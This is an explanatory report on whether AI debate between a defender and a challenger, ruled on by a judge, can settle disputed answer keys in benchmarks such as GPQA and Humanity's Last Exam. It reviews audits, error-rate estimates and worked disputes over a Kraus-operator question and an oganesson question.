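# AI debate for settling disputed answer keys in expert-written benchmarks

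## How answer keys are made and how a debate could test them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Specialists, often people with doctorates, write the questions for the hardest question-answering benchmarks, because the best systems now get nearly everything right on older tests. Each question has an answer key, or gold label, which is the answer the benchmark records as correct. A program compares a system's answer with the key, gives a point for a match, and reports the share of matches as the score.

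The experts who write answer keys sometimes make mistakes, and re-checking has found wrong keys in several well-known benchmarks. Checking is expensive because it usually takes another specialist to confirm an error. Debate between AI systems might do part of the checking. One system defends the key, another attacks it, and a judge who may know less than either decides which has the better case.

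### Where a key comes from

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes how a benchmark of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects was made. A subject expert writes a question and its answer. The organisers then test the question on several leading language models and reject it as too easy if they answer it correctly. Graduate-level reviewers give feedback on the remaining questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approve or reject each one in a second round. After release, the organisers also invited the public to report errors.

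The filter against models removes easy questions only when their keys are right. If the writer's answer is wrong, a model that works out the right one will fail to match the key, so the question looks hard and passes. That leaves the reviewers as the main safeguard, and a reviewer from a neighbouring field may be able to check little more than whether the writer's reasoning sounds plausible.

A wrong key penalises a system that answers correctly and rewards one that repeats the writer's mistake. If 50 keys out of 1,000 are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a system can score higher only by reproducing errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of something like this in two subjects, where models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The models may have memorised the test.

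Revising a benchmark can also change rankings a lot. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top on one benchmark after researchers revised it. Wrong keys may explain only a small part of that jump, though. The benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a post by the Stanford AI Lab reports that about 93% of the roughly 30 faulty items among its first 100 had a sound question and a sound key, but the scoring program had misread the answers.

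### What a dispute can turn up

A key is disputed when a model, an expert or a statistical check contradicts it. The dispute may have several causes, which call for different repairs. Gema and colleagues devised a sequence of checks for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 14 experts applied it to 5,700 questions. The experts asked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the key. The table uses Gema and colleagues' categories and adds two: outdated facts, which they discuss without giving them a category, and the grading fault from the Stanford AI Lab.

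| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The source gives B as the answer; the benchmark records C | Replace the key |
| Several defensible answers | A logic item accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same | Accept both, or remove the item |
| No correct option | Someone cut five options to four and lost the right one | Restore the option, or remove the item |
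| Ambiguous question | A legal question assumes US law without mentioning it | Reword it, or mark it ambiguous |
| Outdated fact | An accounting question rests on a standard that has since changed | Update the key, or date the question |
| Grading fault | The right answer is "$4.00" and the program accepts only "4" | Fix the program; leave the key alone |

Only the first row fits well into a debate between two answers. Gema and colleagues mention a question about Ethiopians' views in 2013 of how corrupt their political parties were. The website Our World in Data seems to support the key, but Transparency International's survey contradicts it. Two debaters could each honestly cite a respectable source, and a judge who had to name a winner would be claiming more certainty than the evidence supports.

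It is also quite possible that a disputed key is right. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, sent the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly back to experts, and warned that when nearly every model disagrees with a key, the question may just be hard. Two recent audits suggest how often suspect keys turn out to be right. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, automated checks flagged 462 items. Experts left 350 of them unchanged and corrected 112, in some cases by adjusting the scoring rule rather than the answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question when at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An AI verifier with access to authoritative sources then checked about 1,000 of these questions. It judged 238 keys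 wrong and 653 right, found both the key and the models' answer wrong in 16 cases, and could not decide the rest.

If the verifier was right, at least half the models made the same mistake on each of those 653 questions. A mistake made by several models, or by a model and the question writer, is called a shared error. Because of shared errors, disagreement from most models is a reason to check a key but a poor reason to change it. When the models share the writer's mistake, nobody disputes the key, so a procedure that examines only disputed keys will miss the error.

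### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses.

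"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to know about the passport beforehand, because each debater had a reason to raise whatever would hurt the other's case. Nobody listed all the considerations for and against each place. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and if both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about the rest of the tree.

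A mathematical example shows how debate could settle a claim that the judge cannot check directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below a number so large that the judge cannot count them. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, roughly those that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. They present this as an analogy and don't guarantee that it holds for real models.

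The hope that debate will work with real models and judges rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. A liar has to keep a false story consistent under questioning, while the opponent needs to find only one hole in it. Irving and colleagues also give reasons for doubt: people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a judge may be unable to follow the decisive point, as when the alleged error is in one lemma of a proof thousands of pages long. Researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* report that AI judges can also be sensitive to who speaks last.

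To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. In the consultancy setup in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a single expert model argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues back. In most such experiments the assigned answer is wrong about half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only about half the time. Consultancy resembles what happens when someone asks a chatbot to explain why a key is mistaken and finds the explanation convincing.

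The word "debate" is sometimes used more loosely. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. In some of the work it describes, several copies of a model talk until they agree. For a disputed key, it matters that the debaters argue against each other and that the judge is not one of them.

### From a contested key to a verdict

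Applied to a benchmark, the procedure would run like this.

1. Someone contests a key. The objection may come from an expert, from a group of models that agree on another answer, or from a statistical check, but it has to produce a specific alternative.
2. One AI system, the defender, argues for the existing key. Another, the challenger, argues that the key is wrong and that the alternative is right.
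3. They exchange arguments for a fixed number of turns, each responding to the other.
4. A judge, who may be a person, a model or a panel, rules on the exchange.
5. The maintainers of the benchmark keep the key, replace it, mark the question as ambiguous, or remove it.

The fourth step requires deciding whether to tell the judge which answer is official, since a judge who knows may defer to it. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) put nine real disputes over keys from Humanity's Last Exam to a panel of four models, once with the answers anonymous and once with the key labelled. On one question, three of the four models rejected the key when it was unlabelled, but only one did when it was labelled. Saldivar and Slivinski judged the effect minimal over the whole set, but nine questions is a small sample, and hiding the label takes no extra work.

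The judge also needs more than two verdicts, because both debaters may be defending wrong answers. This happens when no option is correct, or when the challenger spots a real error but proposes a wrong replacement. Elasky and Nakasako let the judge in their debate experiments declare that both sides had lost. Without a verdict like this, the judge cannot reach the last two outcomes in step five.

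Irving and colleagues intended debate for training models rather than for testing answer keys. In training, the judge's verdicts are the reward from which the debaters learn, over many games, what wins. Once trained, the system can answer without a debate. In current work with a similar aim, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate improves the labels used to reward a model in training. They found that it does only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

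When a debate settles a disputed key, its verdict is used directly. The theoretical argument for debate applies to near-perfect play, but the debaters are usually models that nobody has trained to that level. They also have less freedom than in the original game, where both sides choose their answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. The defender of a key must defend it even when it is plainly wrong. A few bad verdicts among thousands probably do little harm to a training run, but a bad verdict on a key goes into the benchmark and misgrades every system that takes the test afterwards.

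### Two ways to get it wrong

The first danger is that a wrong key survives a challenge because its defender persuades the judge, and then looks verified. The key was one expert's unchecked claim before the debate, but now there is a transcript in which the objection lost, so the next person to raise it will have a harder time. The defender may start with an advantage, since the writer's reasoning was plausible enough to get past reviewers once already. Saldivar and Slivinski also point out that judges trained on the same data may have the same blind spot about a theorem, and if the challenger has it too, nobody in the debate will notice the flaw.

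The second danger is that a persuasive challenger overturns a correct key. This adds an error to the benchmark, and strong models may tend to make the same error.

A procedure's correction rate, s, is the share of wrong contested keys that it replaces with the right answer. Its false-overturn rate, f, is the share of right contested keys that it replaces. When most contested keys are right, false overturns can cancel much of the benefit of a high s. With the proportions from the cybersecurity audit, an f of 30% would replace about 196 right keys, while even an s of 100% would correct only 238 wrong ones.

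### How much of this anyone has tried

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on the real disputes of an existing benchmark. The re-checks of GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU and FrontierMath dealt with real disputes, but mostly without a debate. Most debate experiments, by contrast, use questions whose right answer the researchers already know or assume. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), for instance, one model defends the official answer against another model, but the aim is to rank the models rather than to test the answer. Saldivar and Slivinski had a panel of judges assess real disputes without an exchange of arguments. Of the nine cases, the panel sided with the key in one and against it in two, and left six ambiguous.

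Scale, a company that sells training data, has come closer to testing answer keys by debate. Two models solve a problem independently and argue if they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, and a third model rules. Scale says this system caught 82% of the wrong answers in a private set of expert questions, where the errors were real human mistakes, while a single model caught 23%. Across Scale's tests, the system also flagged more right answers as wrong than a single model did, by 29 percentage points on average. For the public questions, from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, Scale had models invent the wrong answers. Invented errors may be easier to expose than ones that a question's author and reviewers missed.

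A smaller test in *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same tension. Five copies of one model, each with a different checking task, debated 195 candidate answers to 58 competition problems. They accepted 3 wrong answers per run, compared with about 25 for a single judge, but they also rejected an average of 21 of the 58 right answers. Rejecting an answer does not in itself overturn the key, but a procedure that treated the two alike would overturn many correct keys. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists and a five-round AI debate separately assessed solutions written by models, and an adjudicator combined their verdicts without seeing which source each came from. The physicists and the debate agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of the cases both covered.

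*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete protocol so far. A critic model must point to a specific error in an answer or defect in the question. The critic and a defender may argue for up to five turns each, and then a panel of other models votes. A unanimous vote is final, and anything else goes to human adjudicators, who spent about 90 hours on the experiment. If an objection to the question is upheld, the question is dropped. The protocol has nearly every step needed to settle a disputed answer key, but the experiment had no answer key to test. Models wrote all 352 mathematics questions, and an answer counted as correct if no critic's objection to it was upheld.

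## GPQA: when expert validators disagree with the question writer

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. "Google-proof" means that a clever person with no training in the field should struggle to answer the questions even with a search engine. According to *GPQA*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, the benchmark's creator, David Rein, wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems in fields where the supervisors lack expertise. Several debate experiments use GPQA because they need questions that experts can answer and the judge cannot. AI companies soon adopted it as an ordinary test of scientific ability.

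It is a useful first case because its makers recorded how often other experts disagreed with the keys.

### How the team built it

One expert wrote each question. Two more experts in the same field, the expert validators, then tried to answer it, as did three skilled people from outside the field. The question could be revised only once, after the first expert validator had commented, so a problem that only the second noticed stayed in.

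In a post on an NYU website, Rein gives rough times of 30 minutes to write a question, 15 for each expert check and 20 for each non-expert check. That comes to two hours per question, at an average of almost $100 an hour. The whole benchmark cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes on a question, partly because the team paid large bonuses for right answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they still chose the keyed answer only 34% of the time; guessing would have given 25%.

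An expert who fails to match the key in fifteen minutes gives only weak evidence that the key is wrong, because the writer spent twice that long writing the question and made it hard on purpose.

The benchmark has 448 questions, but most published scores use a subset of 198 called Diamond. A question qualifies if both experts matched the key, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, adds that at most one of the three non-experts may have answered correctly. The expert rule removes wrong keys, but requiring most non-experts to miss the question tends to keep them, as the filter against models does in Humanity's Last Exam.

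### How many questions contain mistakes

Rein wrote the post after people on Twitter complained about a mistake in one physics question, and replied that there were probably many more. The estimate of how many questions contain mistakes starts from the extended set, which contains every question the writers submitted, before filtering. Expert validators matched the answer key 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might contain mistakes.

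The team read all the responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had explicitly described making a mistake. Counting these cases, about 9% of the total, as agreements raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74% and leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt.

The 26% could be too high, since validators may have made other mistakes without noticing. It could also be too low, since with four options a validator will sometimes match a wrong key by luck. Some of the admissions may also be unreliable. One that Rein quotes begins "I made a careless mistake, indeed", which reads like someone who has just seen the official answer. A validator who reads the writer's solution with nobody arguing against it is much like a judge in consultancy, and some may have accepted it too easily.

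Diamond should have fewer flawed questions because experts agreed on its answers. If agreement guaranteed that a question was sound, all 198 would be, but a validator can reach the writer's answer for a wrong reason. Rein therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound. Rein guesses that false agreement is rare but says this is only an intuition, and the only way Rein can think of to measure it is to have writers and validators discuss each question.

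A rough calculation shows how shared errors could let more faulty questions pass validation. Suppose 26% of the extended set is faulty and a validator matches a faulty key only by luck, one time in four. Two independent validators would both match it one time in sixteen, and only about 3% of the questions that passed both would be faulty. If the validators tended to make the writer's mistake, and so matched faulty keys half the time, about 15% would be faulty.

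### The Kraus-operator question

The physics question that drew the complaint is about a depolarizing channel, a standard model of noise in quantum computing that mixes a quantum state, written ρ, with complete randomness. Physicists describe such a channel with matrices called Kraus operators. Each operator acts on the state, and the results add up to the output. The question lists the operators and asks for the formula for the output.

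The question wrongly referred to the Kraus operators of a state, when Kraus operators belong to channels. The second expert validator pointed this out, suggested better wording and cited a textbook, but the only round of revision was already over.

The first expert validator had answered incorrectly, but blamed carelessness and "liked the question a lot". The validator explained that a solver could skip the calculation and eliminate options that broke the rules any such formula must obey. One such rule, completeness, keeps the total probability at 1. A physicist who later contacted Rein had recognised the keyed answer as correct because it was linear in ρ and satisfied completeness. So experts could find the intended answer despite the faulty wording.

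Rein also says that the coefficient of the first operator, which the question gives as √(1 − 3p/4), should be √(3/4 − 3p/4). This correction looks wrong. If p is the strength of the noise, as is usual, then at p = 0 the channel should leave the state unchanged and the coefficient should be 1. The question's expression, which is the textbook one, gives 1, while Rein's gives about 0.87. It may be just a slip in a blog post, but a maintainer who accepted the correction without checking would have put a new error into the question.

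In a debate over this key, the challenger could win the argument about the wording and still be wrong about the answer. A judge who favoured whichever side made more valid criticisms might replace a correct key. The right outcome is to keep the key and reword the question.

### Later checks of Diamond

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 specialists, 17 with doctorates, review all 198 Diamond questions to build a collection of correct and flawed solutions for research on supervising AI. A language model redrafted each question writer's explanation as numbered steps, which a specialist then accepted, revised or rewrote. The specialists disagreed with the writers on seven questions (3.5%), and for several of those, an original GPQA validator had also expressed doubt. The team set the seven aside as unreliable without deciding who was right.

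That is close to the lower of the two figures calculated above but is probably an underestimate. The specialists worked from the writer's explanation instead of solving each question independently, and an explanation that had already convinced two experts may well have convinced a third.

The same specialists also wrote a misleading explanation for a wrong option on each question, which they hoped was subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. In 19 cases they changed the answer options, most often because they could not write a good enough false case for the original ones. For most Diamond questions, an expert could write a case for a wrong answer that seemed plausible at least to that expert, so a plausible case from a challenger is poor evidence against a key.

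A statistical check found a similar number of possibly wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared how 114 models of different ability answered each question. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the key may be wrong. The method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions in the sample.

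Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms, but only because they had no experts to check GPQA's keys and decided in advance to treat them as correct. They suggest that weaker models guess at random on these questions while stronger ones settle on the same tempting wrong option. That is quite possible, since GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be tempting. But a wrong key would produce the same pattern, so the six keys remain disputed until an expert checks them.

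The disputed questions are not equally suitable for debate. One asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The keyed answer is about 12.6, and the leading alternative is about 3.9. Two debaters could work through the calculation until they found the step they disagree on. Another question asks which pitfalls in genomics are the "most common sources" of errors that are hard to spot, which no calculation will settle.

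For the other benchmarks in the study, Land and Bikel used something close to a debate without rebuttals. GPT-5.4 read the reasoning of up to three models that agreed with the label and up to three that preferred the main alternative, then judged which side was right. People who reviewed the most suspicious items found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes endorsed the existing label when both answers were defensible.

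*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a report by an independent researcher, puts the defective share of Diamond much higher, at 26% or more. The audit used AI models as judges, along with Python calculations and some manual review. Its summary gives two different minimum error rates for another benchmark, 47% and 58%, which casts doubt on the report's reliability.

Current scores also make it hard to believe that a quarter of the keys are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from another testing company, lists GPT-6 Astra as the top model with 96.3%, or about 191 of the 198 keys. If 51 keys were wrong, the model would have to match at least 44 of them, whereas guessing would match about 13. The 26% might still be right if it counts flaws of every kind, since a badly worded question can have a findable answer, as the Kraus-operator question did. It could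 be the share of wrong keys only if models had memorised the keys or had learned to make the same mistakes as the question writers.

### Whether to leave the errors in

Rein makes a good case for not worrying much about wrong keys. If experts agree with 74% of a benchmark's keys, researchers should treat 74% as the ceiling and stop comparing models that score above it. Below the ceiling, higher scores still mean more knowledge and better reasoning, provided that models learn to answer the questions with correct keys before they learn to match the wrong keys. Losing some range at the top is minor compared with the expense of removing the errors. Extra expert time could push the price of a benchmark like GPQA into the high six or even seven figures, and the people who know most already have good jobs. Rein also argues that it matters more whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Questions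 that researchers scrape from the internet or generate with models often get high expert agreement but measure little of interest.

This was sound advice for several years. A model that scored 39% on Diamond, as GPT-4 did when GPQA came out, was clearly worse than one that scored 70%, even if a few of the answer keys were wrong.

Models have reached the top of the range. By September 2026 Vals AI had recorded 26 models above 90%, with the best at 95.45%, and had stopped testing new models on Diamond. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI, calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Fewer than five questions separate the first and tenth models on Vals AI's list. When Epoch AI ran leading models on Diamond in 2025, the standard errors were about two to three percentage points, so a gap that small is mostly noise.

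Rein thought it reasonable to compare models on Diamond above 74%, because its real error rate is probably small. If the seven keys that Recchia and colleagues' specialists disputed are all wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score is already less than one question away from that. By Rein's reasoning, everyone should now stop ranking leading models on Diamond, as Vals AI has done.

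The ceiling gives no protection when researchers use the keys for something other than ranking models. In a debate experiment, for example, they use the key to score the judge's answer. If the key is wrong, they mark a judge as mistaken for seeing through the argument that supports it.

### Predicting the writer's mistakes

According to Rein, a model can pass the ceiling by predicting some of the mistakes in questions, such as a writer's reliance on a common misconception or an obvious typo. The model can then match a faulty key without believing, in any useful sense, that it is true. Rein expects gains above the ceiling to come increasingly from this skill, and thinks it is worth measuring because understanding other people's mistakes is useful in many fields.

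A model that matches a disputed key and then has to argue for it may have worked the answer out, in which case its argument is worth hearing. But if it has reconstructed the writer's mistake, it can probably also reconstruct the reasoning that made the mistake attractive. The judge can't tell which has happened just because a strong model agrees with the key and can explain it fluently.

Models can also match wrong labels because those labels were in their training data. On benchmarks that record which answer people should prefer, Land and Bikel found that one model built to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the labels they had detected as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that it had trained on the test data or that its makers had tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but could not tell which. They found no such pattern on the factual multiple-choice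 tests, which included GPQA.

GPQA's questions and answer keys have been public for years, so a model judge may have memorised the official answer. Hiding which answer is the key would then do little to stop the judge from favouring it.

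## Humanity's Last Exam: two estimates of the share of wrong answers

Unlike GPQA's expert validators, who had to answer each question themselves, the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam only had to judge whether a question was good enough to include, and they could see the writer's answer and explanation while doing so. Two groups have since estimated the share of the exam's chemistry and biology answers that are wrong, with headline figures of 29% and 18% that differ less than they appear to.

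### How the exam chose its questions

Scale and the Center for AI Safety organised the exam and offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Phan and colleagues recorded about 70,000 submission attempts. About 13,000 questions passed a check against leading models and went to human reviewers, and 2,500 made it into the exam. A question with a short exact answer passed the check only if no model tested gave the keyed answer. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model chose the keyed option, since that might have been a lucky guess.

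A filter like this can turn a small share of wrong keys into a large one. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, that at least one model gives the right answer on 85% of the sound questions, and that at least one model matches the wrong key on 5% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 143 sound questions and 48 faulty ones pass the filter, so a quarter of the questions that reach reviewers are faulty. These rates are invented, but they imply that 19% of submissions pass, which is close to the actual share.

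The filter may also have led writers into mistakes. If the models answered a question correctly, its writer had a reason to add a twist and try again, and a twist hard enough to make the models fail may have made the writer get the answer wrong too. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, thinks this incentive produced "gotcha" questions that confused both writers and reviewers.

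The reviewers' instructions called for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", but reviewers did not have to verify the whole explanation if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA allowed about fifteen minutes for each expert check, and its questions, unlike those in Humanity's Last Exam, had not already been through a filter that raises the share of wrong answer keys.

After the benchmark's release, Scale AI announced a bug bounty for major errors in the questions or answers. Only the first person to report an error could expect a reward, and minor typos did not count. A bounty is a cheap way to find errors that people happen to notice, but it does not estimate how many remain.

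### Why the two estimates differ

FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Experts in the two fields evaluated answers and the question writers' explanations, and FutureHouse used its AI tools to search the literature for evidence. FutureHouse concluded that 29 ± 3.7% of the questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. It also released a smaller set, now 149 questions, that both people and AI tools had validated.

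The Decoder reported the finding in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, but an answer key that conflicts with the literature is disputed and not necessarily wrong, because published papers can be mistaken or out of date and can contradict one another.

The margin of error also looks too small. FutureHouse describes the ± 3.7 points as a 95% confidence interval, but an interval that narrow would normally require a random sample of about 580 questions, which is more than the exam has in chemistry and biology. For a sample of 150, 3.7 points is almost exactly one standard error. If FutureHouse reported the standard error by mistake, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 36%.

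The organisers responded with their own review, covering biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, compared with an earlier figure of 15.4% for the whole exam. They added that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

The counting rule accounts for about seven of the eleven percentage points between 18% and 29%, and the other four are well within the wider sampling error. Only the organisers' review also covered health questions. It counted experts who disagreed, whereas FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published evidence.

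Suppose, as a made-up example, that 15 keys out of 100 are wrong, and that two reviewers each notice 90% of the wrong keys and mistakenly object to 5% of the right ones. If one objection is enough to flag a question, they flag about 23, including practically all the wrong keys and about eight right ones. If both must object, they flag about 12, including hardly any right keys, but they miss about three of the wrong ones. The longer list is better for choosing which keys to debate, as long as the debate can then clear the right keys.

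Expert reviewers of this exam often disagree. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students examined physics questions on which an automatic grader had marked a model wrong, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 84 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and gave conflicting labels to 24 of them. In all 24, one student blamed the benchmark and the other did not. In 13 of these, the other student thought the model had got the answer wrong. A third review settled each conflict, but with only one reviewer, the count of benchmark errors would have depended on which student that was.

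Phan and colleagues defend their figure as typical of difficult benchmarks and point out, correctly, that doctors often disagree about complex health topics. This is a weak defence of the answer keys, because the reviewers were supposed to admit only questions with a single correct answer, and a question that divides competent doctors probably doesn't have one.

The exam has wrong answers in physics as well as in chemistry and biology. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had an answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. The 99 were all text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the 16% rate may not hold for the rest of the physics questions.

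### Re-checking the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged separately whether the question, the answer and the explanation were valid. Several AI models then tried each question eight times, to see whether they could reproduce the key. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and kept a question only if they had positive reason to think its wording and answer were sound. The 668 questions kept unchanged are called the Gold set.

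The second stage was for faulty questions that looked repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, first to the question, then to the worked solution and finally to the answer. Models could also propose corrections. Internal experts then chose among the proposals or combined them, and had to preserve what the question was meant to test. They revised 1,143 questions this way and left 689 as uncertain, noting the expertise each would need.

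Many revisions repaired only an explanation or some notation, and "uncertain" often means that the experts could not verify an answer, so this does not show that only 668 of the 2,500 keys are right. The uncertain labels are concentrated in certain subjects. Among mathematics questions that missed the Gold set, reviewers judged about 60% of the answers valid and 37% invalid, so they could nearly always decide. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they were unsure about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. A judge who only hears two models argue should not be expected to settle answers that experts with time to check could not.

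Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. Scores rose by about 8 to 11 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43% overall and from 14% to 52% on the changed questions. The ranking of the seven models in the results table stayed the same, except that two models that had tied before the revisions no longer did.

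These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of questions with a fault that affected scores. For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. Scores on the unchanged questions should have stayed the same, so the changed ones must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Some revisions changed the question rather than the key, but the uncertain questions may include more wrong keys. The estimate is in the same range as the organisers' 25% and FutureHouse's 29%, although it covers every subject.

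GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored higher on the repaired questions than on the rest. If 26% is right, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the repaired questions and about 40% on the unchanged ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47% and about 31%. The filter would produce this gap if it had let in easy questions because their keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that the experts who chose the new answers had seen what models proposed and accepted it too readily. An error the models shared could then have become the official answer, which would also have raised their scores.

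As precautions against this, Zhai and colleagues treated agreement among models as a clue, left the final decision to people, and preferred losing a valid question to accepting a faulty one. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the comparison, but the Qwen model in the results table gained no more than its competitors.

Some researchers now avoid the disputed keys. *ODSA* (2026), for instance, describes a test on 50 questions from the text-only part of the Gold set. Others still use the original exam, including for experiments related to debate, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

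### A debate about oganesson

One of the questions that FutureHouse criticised is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson, element 118, which exists only when physicists make it, and they have made about five atoms. In a debate, the challenger would need another answer, most obviously radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature.

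The defender has a better case than one might expect. Oganesson belongs to group 18 of the periodic table, whose elements are usually called the noble gases. Physicists at Dubna in Russia first made it in 2002, which explains why the question includes that year. The date would be pointless if the answer were radon. An element with one or two atoms on Earth is also surely rarer than radon, which seeps into basements.

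The challenger can reply that oganesson is probably neither noble nor a gas. Nobody has measured either property, but calculations predict that it would be fairly reactive and solid at room temperature. Surveys of the noble gases on Earth, including one published in 2002, leave it out. The challenger can also argue that oganesson was absent in 2002 rather than rare, because an atom of it decays in about a thousandth of a second, so there was none on Earth for practically the whole year.

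The defender might answer that one atom lasting a thousandth of a second averages about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ atoms over the year. That is more than zero and much less than the amount of radon, so oganesson would still be the rarest. The challenger would object that nobody measures the composition of the Earth this way.

The judge could check nearly every fact in this exchange and still not know who should win.

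| Point | How the judge could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oganesson is in group 18 | Look at a periodic table | Does "noble gas" name a group or describe how a substance behaves? |
| Physicists first made it in 2002 | Read the report of the discovery | Is an atom made in an accelerator part of "terrestrial matter"? |
| It decays in about a millisecond | Read the same report | Can something be the rarest if it is nearly always absent? |
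| It would probably be solid and reactive | Read the calculations; there are no measurements | Does a prediction disqualify it? |
| Surveys of noble gases omit it | Read the surveys | Did their authors exclude it on principle, or just have no reason to mention it? |

A judge who asks what the writer meant will choose oganesson, because of the date, but one who asks what a geochemist would say will probably choose radon. Neither debater has had to lie, so the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute doesn't help here. If the judge can only choose a side, the verdict will depend on which of these questions the judge happens to ask, and the losing answer will look refuted when it wasn't.

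The debate would still help the exam's maintainers by showing them which words to change. The answer to "Which naturally occurring noble gas is rarest on Earth?" is radon, and the answer to "Which element in group 18 did physicists first make in 2002?" is oganesson, though the second question is too trivial for this exam. FutureHouse thought the original question was trivia too, and neither answer can fix that.

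Other disputes from the exam suit a debate much better. Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer key to an algebraic geometry question, which gave a formula for the dimension of a space for every whole number n. The correct formula is n(n + 1)/2. The official formula fails for small values of n, so the challenger only has to pick one such value and ask the defender to work out that case. The judge needs some mathematics to follow the calculation, but far less than it takes to derive the formula.

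A question about medicines shows how debate might miss a wrong key. The question is how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampules, which should be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. But AI research tools often repeat the exam's answer, and FutureHouse suspects that they rely on a misleading slide from a presentation on the California pharmacy board's website. A challenger that trusts the slide will never contest the key. If another challenger contests it, the defender can cite the slide, which looks official, and a judge who doesn't open the standard itself may well accept the answer.

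### Four AI judges and nine disputes

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski produced harder disputes, over keys that experts had already checked. Their system, Theoria, breaks a model's solution into small steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the question. It certifies an answer only if AI judges accept every step. They ran it on 185 questions from the Gold set, and it certified 105 answers, nine of which contradicted the key.

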